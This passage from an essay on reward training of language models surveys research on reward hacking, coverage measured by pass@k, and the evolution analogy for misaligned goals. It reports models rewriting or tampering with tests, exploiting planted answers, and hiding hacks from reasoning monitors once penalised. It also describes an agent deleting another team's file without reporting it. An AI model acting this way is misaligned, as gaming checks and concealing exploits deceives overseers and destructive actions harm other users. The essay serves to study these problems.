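The curves have the shape that the growth example predicts, but the run involved more than a switch between two fixed solutions. For a period in between, the model wrote honest but narrow programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. The model's abilities also changed. Beigi and colleagues showed saved copies of the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The model first became better at judging correctness, then at predicting acceptance, and then at describing loopholes, all before hacking became frequent. Copies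 that seldom hacked but did well on these questions came from runs in which the model later hacked a great deal. In one sorting problem, the model treated the always-equal object as a legitimate solution in its written reasoning at step 40. By step 140, it acknowledged that the object did not sort anything but that the tests would accept it.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that hacking can appear, recede and return. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems, and gave them permission to rewrite the function that tested their answers, though the prompt did not encourage them to do so. Both models went through these three phases in all five repetitions.

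- For about 10 steps, many answers rewrote the tests but failed, because the new tests contained checks that the model's own program could not pass.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, and replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. This soon dominated training.

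Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what a passing answer looks like from their honest attempts in the middle phase, which made the later hacks better. The growth law allows a simpler explanation. Print-only rewrites may have been present but rare from the beginning, and grown unnoticed while the common, failing rewrites died out. Counting print-only rewrites during the middle phase would help decide between the two explanations.

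The rewards help explain why the models went back to hacking. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test, so a working hack earned 3.5. A model that solves a tenth of its problems honestly earns at most 0.8 on average, 2.7 less than the hack. If it solves nine tenths, it earns up to 3.2, and the gap shrinks to 0.3. Under the growth law, the hack then spreads nine times more slowly. Consistent with this, Wu and Tang found that on easier problems Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. Hacking also returned sooner as they lowered the maximum number of correct answers that could count in each step from 50 to 10.

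### Unintended solutions to a correct reward

Training can reach an unintended solution even when the reward is faultless. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggestion from another person, and the suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. With four options, guessing earns the reward 25% of the time, while copying suggestions that are right half the time earns it 50% of the time. After 100 updates, the models trained with suggestions that were at least 50% accurate followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Price's equation, which Soubki and colleagues computed from the probabilities before and after each update, closely tracked the change.

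Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, hid the correct answer to each mathematics problem inside what looked like an identification number. Accuracy on the training problems rose sharply, while accuracy on test problems without the hidden answer stagnated. By about training step 20, more than 90% of the answers they examined relied on the number, though the model often wrote out plausible working that never mentioned it. The researchers found a similar gap on multiple-choice logic puzzles with no planted hints, because a model choosing from a small set of answers can earn the reward by picking whichever is most often right.

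All of these responses gave correct answers, so even a perfect checker of final answers would have accepted them. Training was meant to teach a way of finding the answer, but the reward did not measure how the answer was found.

### How often current models cheat

These experiments used small or medium-sized models and, in most cases, loopholes that the researchers had planted. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, covers models that people already use. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect.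 In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

The table gives the rates for eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude and Grok models come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

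| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Training with rewards doesn't inevitably lead to cheating, since the best model cheats about one eightieth as often as the worst. Rates differ almost as widely among Google's three models. But the tracker measures finished models, so it cannot show whether a low rate comes from better rewards, later safety training, or something else. The rate is also an average, so 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the agent almost never cheats, or that it cheats a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others.

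*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. Some models that learn to hack during training also misbehave in other ways, although *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports that an attempt to reproduce this gave inconsistent results.

### Closing one route and opening another

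Sims needed only one repair to block an exploit, but the computer scientist Charles Ofria, whose experience is also described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, needed three. He wanted to stop populations of self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he tested it in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

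The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The programs evolved to randomise whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped the tasks in half of its runs had an even chance of surviving the test and could copy quickly afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main environment and removing any program that was about to copy faster than its ancestors.

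Google had a similar experience with written reasoning, the text that a model produces before its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any product. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the numbers, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which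 is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

Under the growth law, a small penalty is enough to cause such a shift. Suppose that open and silent hacks earn the same reward, except that the penalty is subtracted for open ones. The odds of a hack being silent rose from 0.126 to 0.572, a factor of 4.5. Since e^1.5 is about 4.5, a penalty of 0.1 would produce this change in 15 units of time. Silent hacks were already present at the start, so the penalty only had to make their reward higher than that of open hacks.

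OpenAI had reported the same danger in March 2025. In the experiments in *CoT Monitoring*, a second model judged the reasoning of the model in training, and that judgement became part of the reward. Light optimisation produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but under heavier optimisation the agents kept reward hacking and stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

Beigi and colleagues saw models move between exploits when they changed the reward during training. When they blocked some of the loopholes, the models turned to others that still earned reward. When they used the complete tests as the reward, visible hacking declined, but the models could still explain how to exploit the old tests. Hacking returned quickly after the old tests were restored.

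### When small improvements do reach the target

Stepwise improvement arrives at the intended solution if no available exploit earns more than the honest solution does. This is a weaker requirement than an unhackable reward. Suppose that an honest attempt succeeds with probability h and earns 1 when it does, and that the verifier catches a share d of exploits and gives them nothing. An exploit then earns 1 − d on average, which is less than h if

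d > 1 − h

| Honest success rate | Share of exploits the verifier must catch |
|---|---|
| 90% | more than 10% |
| 50% | more than 50% |
| 10% | more than 90% |
| 1% | more than 99% |

A mediocre verifier can be good enough for problems the model usually solves, but it makes cheating the better strategy on problems at the limit of the model's ability. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that Phi-4-mini did not cheat on easier problems. It suggests that developers should expect more cheating when they move a model to harder tasks without improving the tests.

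A climb can also end well if it stops in time. In Beigi and colleagues' run, a developer who kept the copy from step 100 would have had a model that succeeded 49% of the time. The penalty that keeps a model close to its starting version has a similar effect. If it is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

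(starting share) × e^(reward/β)

This is the growth law with 1/β in place of time. In the example, a penalty with β = 0.1 holds the model permanently at time 10, where 78% of its answers are honest. With β = 0.02, it ends at time 50, where 94% are exploits. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) proved more generally, in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, that under any fixed penalty of this kind, a single strategy takes over almost completely if its lead in reward is large enough. They studied models that lose alternative methods of solving mathematics problems, but the result also applies to exploits.

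Both remedies require someone to know where true performance peaks. In the example, the ideal value of β is about 0.11, but the developer can't find it from the proxy reward alone. The developer needs a second, better measure of performance, at least on a sample of problems, and must not train on that measure.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackability relative to a starting point, called the base policy. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlated with short commutes as long as cars drove as people typically do, but the policy that maximised average speed did worse than typical human driving. By this standard, the model in the growth example is a great improvement at time 10, with 78% honest answers instead of 1%, and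 becomes a failure only much later. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy repaired by its method is not hackable in this looser sense. This guarantee rules out results worse than the starting point, but a model could still lose most of its earlier gains.

### Whether better verifiers remove the problem or move it

One view is that hacking comes from bad tests and will fade as they improve. Sims's repair worked, and true success never has to fall if the reward is the complete set of tests. The table of thresholds also supports this view, since a verifier doesn't have to catch everything.

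The opposing view is that each repair sends the search to the next exploit. Skalse and colleagues' theorem guarantees that one nearly always exists in principle. The growth law makes this more worrying, because an exploit that starts a thousand times rarer than the one a developer has just blocked needs only 69 more units of time to become as common as that one was, if its reward advantage is again 0.1.

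The thresholds in the table also assume that a model cheats on every problem or on none. A more capable model could solve the problems it can and cheat on the rest. On a problem where an honest attempt would earn nothing, cheating increases the model's expected reward even if the verifier misses only 1% of exploits. Beigi and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn to cheat in this way, because their ability to judge whether a solution is correct improved first.

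A developer can restore the balance by making a caught exploit worse than an honest failure. If a caught exploit costs c, cheating on an impossible problem earns (1 − d) − dc on average, which is negative when

c > (1 − d)/d

The penalty must exceed about 0.11 if the verifier catches 90% of exploits, and 1 if it catches half. But this calculation treats the detection rate, d, as fixed, and Google's run shows that it isn't. Penalising the exploits the verifier catches favours those it misses, so d falls as training goes on.

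Newer detectors examine the model's internals instead of its answers. Wu and Tang measured how strongly the network's internal activity pointed in a direction associated with shortcuts, and reduced the credit for answers that scored high. This suppressed hacking more reliably than removing the same signal while the model wrote its answers. Wang and colleagues identified hacks from how training on each piece of reasoning would change the weights. On programming problems, their detector scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 10% for a language model that read the reasoning. Using the detector to choose training examples reduced hacking. These signals are harder for a model to disguise than words are, but rewarding a model for scoring low on any detector could, over a long enough training run, favour hacks that the detector misses.

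Better verifiers seem to remove the problem for tasks that a model already does well, but to shift it to the remaining loopholes for tasks that the model mostly fails. Developers care most about these harder tasks, because the model has the most to learn from them. Researchers could test this effect of verifiers by training copies of one model on problems of several difficulties, with a verifier that accepted a known share of exploits. If hacking became common only where that share exceeded the honest success rate, ordinary improvements to the tests would usually be enough. If hacking appeared on the unsolved problems at every difficulty, however small the share, the models would be cheating selectively, and the developer would have to close almost every loophole or penalise detected cheating heavily.

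## Whether reward training finds new solutions or selects ones the model already had

Rewards can strengthen a solution only if the model sometimes produces it. Pretraining gives a language model many possible solutions before reinforcement learning begins, so the model starts high up the mountain, unlike Dawkins's climber, who starts at the foot. Some researchers think reward training makes answers the model could already give more likely, while others think it builds procedures the model lacked.

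### Counting successes in many attempts

The main test in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a success rate of one in a thousand, this is 0.1% for a single attempt, 12% for 128 attempts and 64% for 1,024. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number that are right, c. They then calculate

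1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. One right answer in 1,024, for example, gives a pass@256 of 25%. The score for a set of problems is the average over all of them.

Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves 60 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 54%, but its pass@k cannot exceed 60%, so the original model does better with 18 or more attempts per problem.

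### Original models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, as well as on programming and questions about pictures. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the originals overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128.

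The table follows one GRPO run with Qwen2.5-7B. Omni-MATH is a set of hard competition problems, and the scores are for problems the model did not train on.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

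On Omni-MATH, single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, while coverage, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, fell by five percentage points. On MATH500, coverage hardly changed. The original model already solved all but about 19 of the 500 problems within 256 attempts, so training had little room to add new ones. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all of which slightly raised coverage on MATH500. Their results are better evidence that ordinary training adds little coverage than that it always reduces coverage.

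A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the original model could guess without reasoning, then read its working for the hardest ones it still solved. Excluding one ambiguous case, it had at least one sound solution for five of six problems. The results were similar for programming, where guessing is much harder because a program has to pass a set of tests.

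Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the trained models' lines of reasoning already existed in the original models. They measured the probability that the original model assigned to the trained model's answers, and it was about the same as for the answers the original model tended to give. But they tested only two problems, with 16 answers from each model, which is weak evidence for a claim about all reasoning.

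*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a more direct test on a small mathematics model. The test used 29 school-level problems that the model got wrong before training, when it always chose the likeliest next token, but got right afterwards. Given 64 sampled attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29, and its single attempts succeeded 23.5% of the time on average. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers better, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

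### Problems the original model never solves

A language model gives almost every possible answer some small probability, so with enough attempts it would solve almost any problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their case on practical numbers of attempts. The best replies to their argument therefore come from tasks that the original model fails even when given as many attempts as is practical.

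Sun and colleagues point to ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for much longer than usual and expanded coverage on puzzles the original model did poorly on. In their own Manufactoria experiment, a model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving nearly every puzzle.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could observe the process directly because they controlled everything the model had learned. They trained a network from scratch on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them, such as replacing *dff* with *b*. The pretraining data contained only chains of steps that each applied a single rule. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a particular letter, writing out its steps within 256 tokens, and it earned a reward only if it ended with that letter. The single-rule steps for the easiest problems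 just fit within the limit, but harder problems needed too many, so the model had to find shortcuts.

The original model made 1,024 attempts at each of 80 problems, with 16 problems at each of five levels of difficulty. It solved 62.5% of the problems at the easiest level, 19% at the second, 6% at the third and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning on the first three levels, the model could reliably solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

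Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the rules. At first the model became better at applying single rules. After about 5,000 rounds of training, it increasingly merged several steps into one. If the rules turn *ae* into *c* and *bc* into *a*, for example, it could go straight from *bae* to *a*. By round 12,500, merged steps were more common than single-rule steps. The model reused them on new problems, and later learned to apply two unrelated rules at once.

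The reward did not check whether the steps were valid, so an invalid shortcut could also earn it. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a method that trains a model only on its own correct answers. That method improved faster at first but then levelled off, and most of its shortcuts were invalid. The difference is that GRPO also learns from wrong answers. When it compares answers to the same problem, it changes the probability of a feature, such as a particular shortcut, in proportion to

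(share of right answers with the feature) − (share of wrong answers with the feature)

If an invalid shortcut appears in a quarter of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, GRPO makes it less likely. A method that discards the wrong answers and trains only on the right ones teaches the model to copy the shortcut from the right answers that contain it.

The rewriting task is artificial, but a test in which Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, had to simplify logical circuits gave a similar result. In 16 attempts, the model trained with GRPO found valid short solutions that the original model rarely found in 1,024.

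### Selection that builds

Reward training can find a solution that the model did not usefully have before, even if it works only by selection. Dawkins's *Hamlet* program reached its target by selection alone, because each round changed what the next round was likely to produce. Reward training can work in the same way when easier problems prepare a model for harder ones. For example, a model that succeeds 10% of the time on each step of a ten-step procedure would complete the whole procedure once in ten billion attempts, so even its pass@1024 would be practically zero. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it would complete the whole procedure 35% of the time.

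Training still depends on what the model can produce, much as Fodor's hidden constraints limit what selection can work with. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned from worked examples of forward reasoning, backward reasoning, or some of each. Reinforcement learning on harder problems then taught the model with mixed examples to choose the right strategy for each kind of problem. Models with only one strategy improved on the problems that suited it and made essentially no progress on the others. Reward training seems able to combine familiar steps, but a quite different approach may have to come from elsewhere.

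Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) supplied that outside help in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. In another version, they gave the model a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 problems. The model typically needed a little more than 32 attempts to solve ten of them, and the other ten were just beyond what it could solve in 256. They then continued with reinforcement learning and repeated the process twice, which raised pass@256 to 9.8 points above the original. Coverage can therefore grow, but part of what the model learned came from the teacher.

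### Coverage under evolution strategies

The loss of coverage may come from how reinforcement learning updates a model. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and average them, giving more influence to changes that score higher. The tests used models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and up to 128 attempts per problem. On school-level mathematics, evolution strategies typically matched reinforcement learning at two attempts per problem and did better with more. The original model never overtook the version trained by evolution strategies.

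For one mathematics model with seven billion weights, they counted the problems it solved only after each method was applied and the problems it solved only before.

| Problems | Evolution strategies, gained | Evolution strategies, lost | Reinforcement learning, gained | Reinforcement learning, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |
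| Total | 84 | 24 | 52 | 106 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning gained 52 problems and lost twice as many. On more than a quarter of the lost ones, it gave almost the same wrong answer every time. The gains are hard to reconcile with the view that such training adds nothing. But some gains and losses are probably luck, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Comparing two sets of samples from the original model would show how many are due to luck.

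Hayes and colleagues suggest that the methods differ because reinforcement learning raises the probability of particular answers, whereas evolution strategies search for weights that still score well after random changes. They work at a laboratory that develops evolution strategies, and for the larger models they compared their own training with models that other groups trained and published. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) disputes that evolution strategies preserve what a model knew, and criticises earlier work for not closely studying how models degrade as training continues. The two findings could both be right if evolution strategies protect coverage in mathematics but damage unrelated abilities.

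### Improvements close to the starting point

Random changes work at all only if some of them help. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how many do. They added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models 1,000 times and counted the share of changes, δ, that raised the score on a task by a given amount. The chance that at least one of N random changes does so is

1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ

This is the formula for pass@k, with altered models in place of answers. If δ, the share of changes that are useful, is 1%, then 30 changes have a 26% chance of including a useful one, and 500 have a 99% chance. Gan and Isola found that δ rises with the size of the model. Most of the useful changes helped with one task and made the model worse at others.

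They then tried training without climbing. They made up to 5,000 random changes to a model, kept the best 50 altered models, and let them vote on each answer. With the same training computation, this method mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning and evolution strategies on models with up to eight billion weights. The comparison favours random guessing because only that method used voting, which also improves the others. On the Countdown puzzle, one run of 2,000 random guesses took 3.2 minutes on a large cluster and scored 70%, while the other methods scored about 79% with voting after 500 steps.

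Some of the improvement was also superficial. A model with three billion weights reached 86.7% on school-level mathematics. Of that score, 19.0 points came from corrected formatting and 12.3 from correct answers to problems that the original model had got wrong.

Guessing weight changes failed on a model with 0.1 billion weights and on models without pretraining, so training such models still requires a way to find which changes help. Pretraining also has to be varied. In a small experiment, some small weight changes made a network that had learned many kinds of curve better at predicting a straight line. An untrained network had no such changes nearby, and a network that had learned only straight lines had no room left to improve.

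Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, asked how many random changes a search needs to try. They tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on three sets of questions. For every size, the expected gain from the best change found rose quickly at first, with clearly diminishing returns after about 30 to 40 tries. If improvement required one rare direction among billions, larger models should have needed many more tries.

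Liang and colleagues explain this by proposing that only a few directions matter. If a change helps whenever it points the right way along two particular directions, a quarter of random changes will help, whether the model has a thousand weights or a billion. If it had to point the right way along 20 directions, only about one in a million would help. They did not measure the directions, so this remains a hypothesis that fits the results.

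*Hyper-ES* (2026) is more pessimistic. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random change is almost at right angles to the best direction, and a small population hardly improves the odds. Repeated sideways steps can also carry a model far from where it began. *Hyper-ES* therefore restricts the search to a few directions already known to reduce the loss. The geometry is correct, but a change nearly at right angles to the best direction can still help if the benefit from its small useful part outweighs the harm from the rest.

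Useful changes may also run out quickly. In the runs that Dailey and colleagues studied, almost none were left by partway through training, although the model kept improving. Gan and Isola's gains levelled off with more guesses, and they leave open whether guessing can reach dramatically new skills. Their results explain why the first improvements come easily, but not how procedures emerge that appear only after thousands of rounds, like the merged steps in the rewriting task.

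### What "unexpected" means

Whether a solution surprises developers depends on what they knew, which may have little to do with how likely the model was to produce it. Suppose a model uses an exploit in one answer out of a thousand before training. A developer who reads 100 answers has about a 90% chance of not seeing it. If training then makes the exploit common, it will seem new to a developer who missed it, even though the model was already using it before training.

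The merged steps in the rewriting task, by contrast, were very unlikely at first, but anyone who knew about the length limit could have predicted that a successful model would need something like them. Even a solution that is new to the world may not show that reward training created it. Hayes and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with an arrangement of points that no mathematician had found. The result took a search through many candidate proofs, and nobody has reported how likely the model was to find it before reinforcement learning.

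Developers could therefore predict some exploits before training by sampling 10,000 answers from the starting model and inspecting every one that earns the reward. This would almost certainly reveal an exploit that occurs once in a thousand answers, but it would miss one that forms later in training from several harmless habits.

### An experiment to separate the two

A useful test is whether training could have found the solution without first changing the model. If the original model produces it with probability p₀ and training samples M answers, the expected number of successes is p₀ × M. Sun and colleagues sampled 768 programs per step, or 768,000 in 1,000 steps. A solution with a starting probability of one in 10,000 would turn up about 77 times, so selection could make it more common. At one in a trillion, it would almost certainly never turn up unless earlier training had made it more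 likely.

Nobody can measure one in a trillion by sampling the original model, but researchers could estimate it from the trained one. They would sample answers from the trained model and calculate

p₀ ≈ average of (original probability ÷ trained probability), counting wrong answers as zero

This method, called importance sampling, works even if the original model has never succeeded. A few answers can dominate the average, and the estimate will be too low if the trained model has stopped using some of the original's solutions. Researchers would therefore need many samples and several separately trained models.

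Researchers would also need a comparison in which training can select existing solutions but can't build new ones gradually. They would train one copy of the model normally. For the second copy, they would draw the same number of answers from the original model without updating it, then train the copy once on the correct answers. To rule out memorised procedures, both copies should come from a model whose pretraining data the researchers know completely, as in the rewriting task.

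If both copies solved the same new problems, selecting among the original model's answers would be enough to explain the result. If only the normally trained copy solved them, and p₀ × M was far below one, training would have built the solution step by step. The researchers could then repeat the normal training without the easier problems. If the model no longer found the new solutions, training on the easier problems had supplied the intermediate steps.

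## Whether evolution predicts the goals trained systems acquire

The boat that circled a lagoon for points did what its reward favoured, so the fault lay in the reward. A trained system can also fail when its reward is right, by scoring well throughout training and then pursuing something else once conditions change. People who expect this of AI often cite human evolution as a warning, because natural selection favoured whoever left the most descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception.

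*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the name Objective Satisfaction Assumption to the common belief that a model trained to maximise a reward will act to maximise it. The landscape picture encourages this belief because people naturally think of a climber as trying to reach the top.

### The case for the warning

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguished outer alignment, which means making the reward match the intended target, from inner alignment, which means making the trained system's own goal match the reward. By the paper's definition, a system has a goal only if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well by some standard stored inside it. A bottle cap has no goal in this sense, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, and many networks may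 have no goal either.

Their explanation of why training might produce a system that searches starts from the variety of the task. Suppose a task has N variants that each need different behaviour, and training has a total effort P to spend. It costs f(x) to build a network that can do an amount of search x each time it runs, and training spreads the rest of its effort over the variants. Each variant then benefits from

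(P − f(x))/N + x

because the network can aim all of its own search at whichever variant it meets. If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², the best amount of search grows with the number of variants.

| Variants | Best amount of search | Effort per variant with search | Effort per variant without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Search is hardly worth building for two variants, but for 200 it is worth all the effort available. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and note that training by small steps also has to be able to reach such a network. It might not, because a partial search procedure, unlike a partial eye, may not be useful.

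If training does produce a goal, it may be the wrong one. In one example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. Their behavior differs only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, where the agent that seeks red things navigates competently to a red object instead of a door.

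Training may even favour the wrong goal. People care about food, company and avoiding pain, which are much easier to pursue than genetic fitness. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A search by small steps also tends to find such proxies first, because a system that pursues the real objective must also model how the proxies contribute to it, and that modelling is useful only once the simpler parts work.

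Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies on it far more. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he calls it the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence, and gives a reason to expect the same result again. Training tends to correct false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but nothing corrects a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and the wrong behaviour elsewhere. As a system becomes more capable, its abilities should therefore carry over to new conditions better than its goals do. Yudkowsky adds that human behaviour diverged from genetic fitness late, during a burst of new technology. If AI followed the same pattern, a long record of good behaviour would give little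 assurance about how a system would behave later.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, his colleague Nate Soares used food as an example. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but once people had the technology to make Oreos and Doritos, the same taste led them to eat those instead. Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the warning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases it as the claim that knowing how a mind was trained reveals little about what it will want in other conditions. This version of the warning can hold even if AI systems do not go wrong in the way that people did.

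### Pope's two arguments

The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He mainly disputes Soares's forecast in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects that AI systems will at some point start working well far outside their training conditions, and that their alignment will fail when they do. He calls this the sharp left turn and models it on the way humans surpassed chimpanzees in ability.

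Pope explains the human jump by a limitation specific to evolution. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. A brain that updates twice per second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. Culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

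AI training has no such reserve, because developers put most of their computation into one large run and keep the result. Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly, for example if AI systems did AI research. But that would be a different mechanism, and he thinks human history is no guide to it.

This argument is about the speed of progress. If correct, it removes one reason to expect a sudden jump in ability but leaves open what goals a system would have before or after one.

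Pope's separate argument about goals is that a modern person's brain learned in the modern world. The warning instead treats people as systems that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. Comparing ancestral people with modern people is like comparing a maze agent trained on red doors with a new agent trained on blue doors. It would be no surprise if the two agents behaved differently, and the difference would not show what the first agent does when the doors change colour.

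The argument works well for someone who grew up with ice cream. It works less well for people who first encountered contraception as adults, because their brains had already learned a great deal in other conditions. But brains never stop learning, so even these people are not a clear example of a system that has finished learning and then enters a new environment.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied to Pope with a thought experiment. If people had turned out to strive mostly for genetic fitness, and civilisation had developed slowly and steadily, that would have been reassuring. The opposite must then count as a warning. In terms of probability, an observation multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by

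P(observation if the hypothesis is true) / P(observation if it is false)

People's indifference to genetic fitness is strong evidence that training generally fails to instil its objective if that indifference would be much less likely were the hypothesis false. Pope thinks it would be about equally likely either way, because even if learning systems did exactly what they were trained to do, modern people would behave differently from their ancestors, whose brains learned from different experiences.

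Mowshowitz also found this explanation less comforting than Pope did. If a system's goals depend heavily on its training data and conditions, developers who keep changing both may keep changing the goals. Pope answered that he could not see where else the goals would come from. Developers at least choose the data, whereas evolution had no influence over what a child would see on television.

### The dispute over culture

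Pope's explanation of the human jump depends on culture having preserved learning that used to be lost when individuals died. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, considers this speculative at best. Animals already passed on some of what they had learned, for instance when their young imitated them. If passing on more were so valuable, evolution should have favored it sooner. Kulveit suggests that what mattered most may have been the start of cultural evolution, a second search in which ideas spread and compete across many brains.

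*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, an overview of the debate, argues that researchers cannot be confident that AI development lacks an equivalent, because they do not agree on whether symbolic language, better imitation or new social structures caused the jump in human capabilities. This weakens Pope's first argument but not the one about goals.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, points out in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that progress requires more than sharing ideas. People also have to select the ideas that make sense and build on them. A system that can do all of this changes its own conditions, because each discovery gives it new options. People invented video games, ice cream and hormonal birth control, which took them out of the environment that had shaped their drives. Byrnes sees a danger even if progress is gradual, because a system that keeps making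 discoveries will keep facing choices that nobody tested it on.

### Evolution as the engineer

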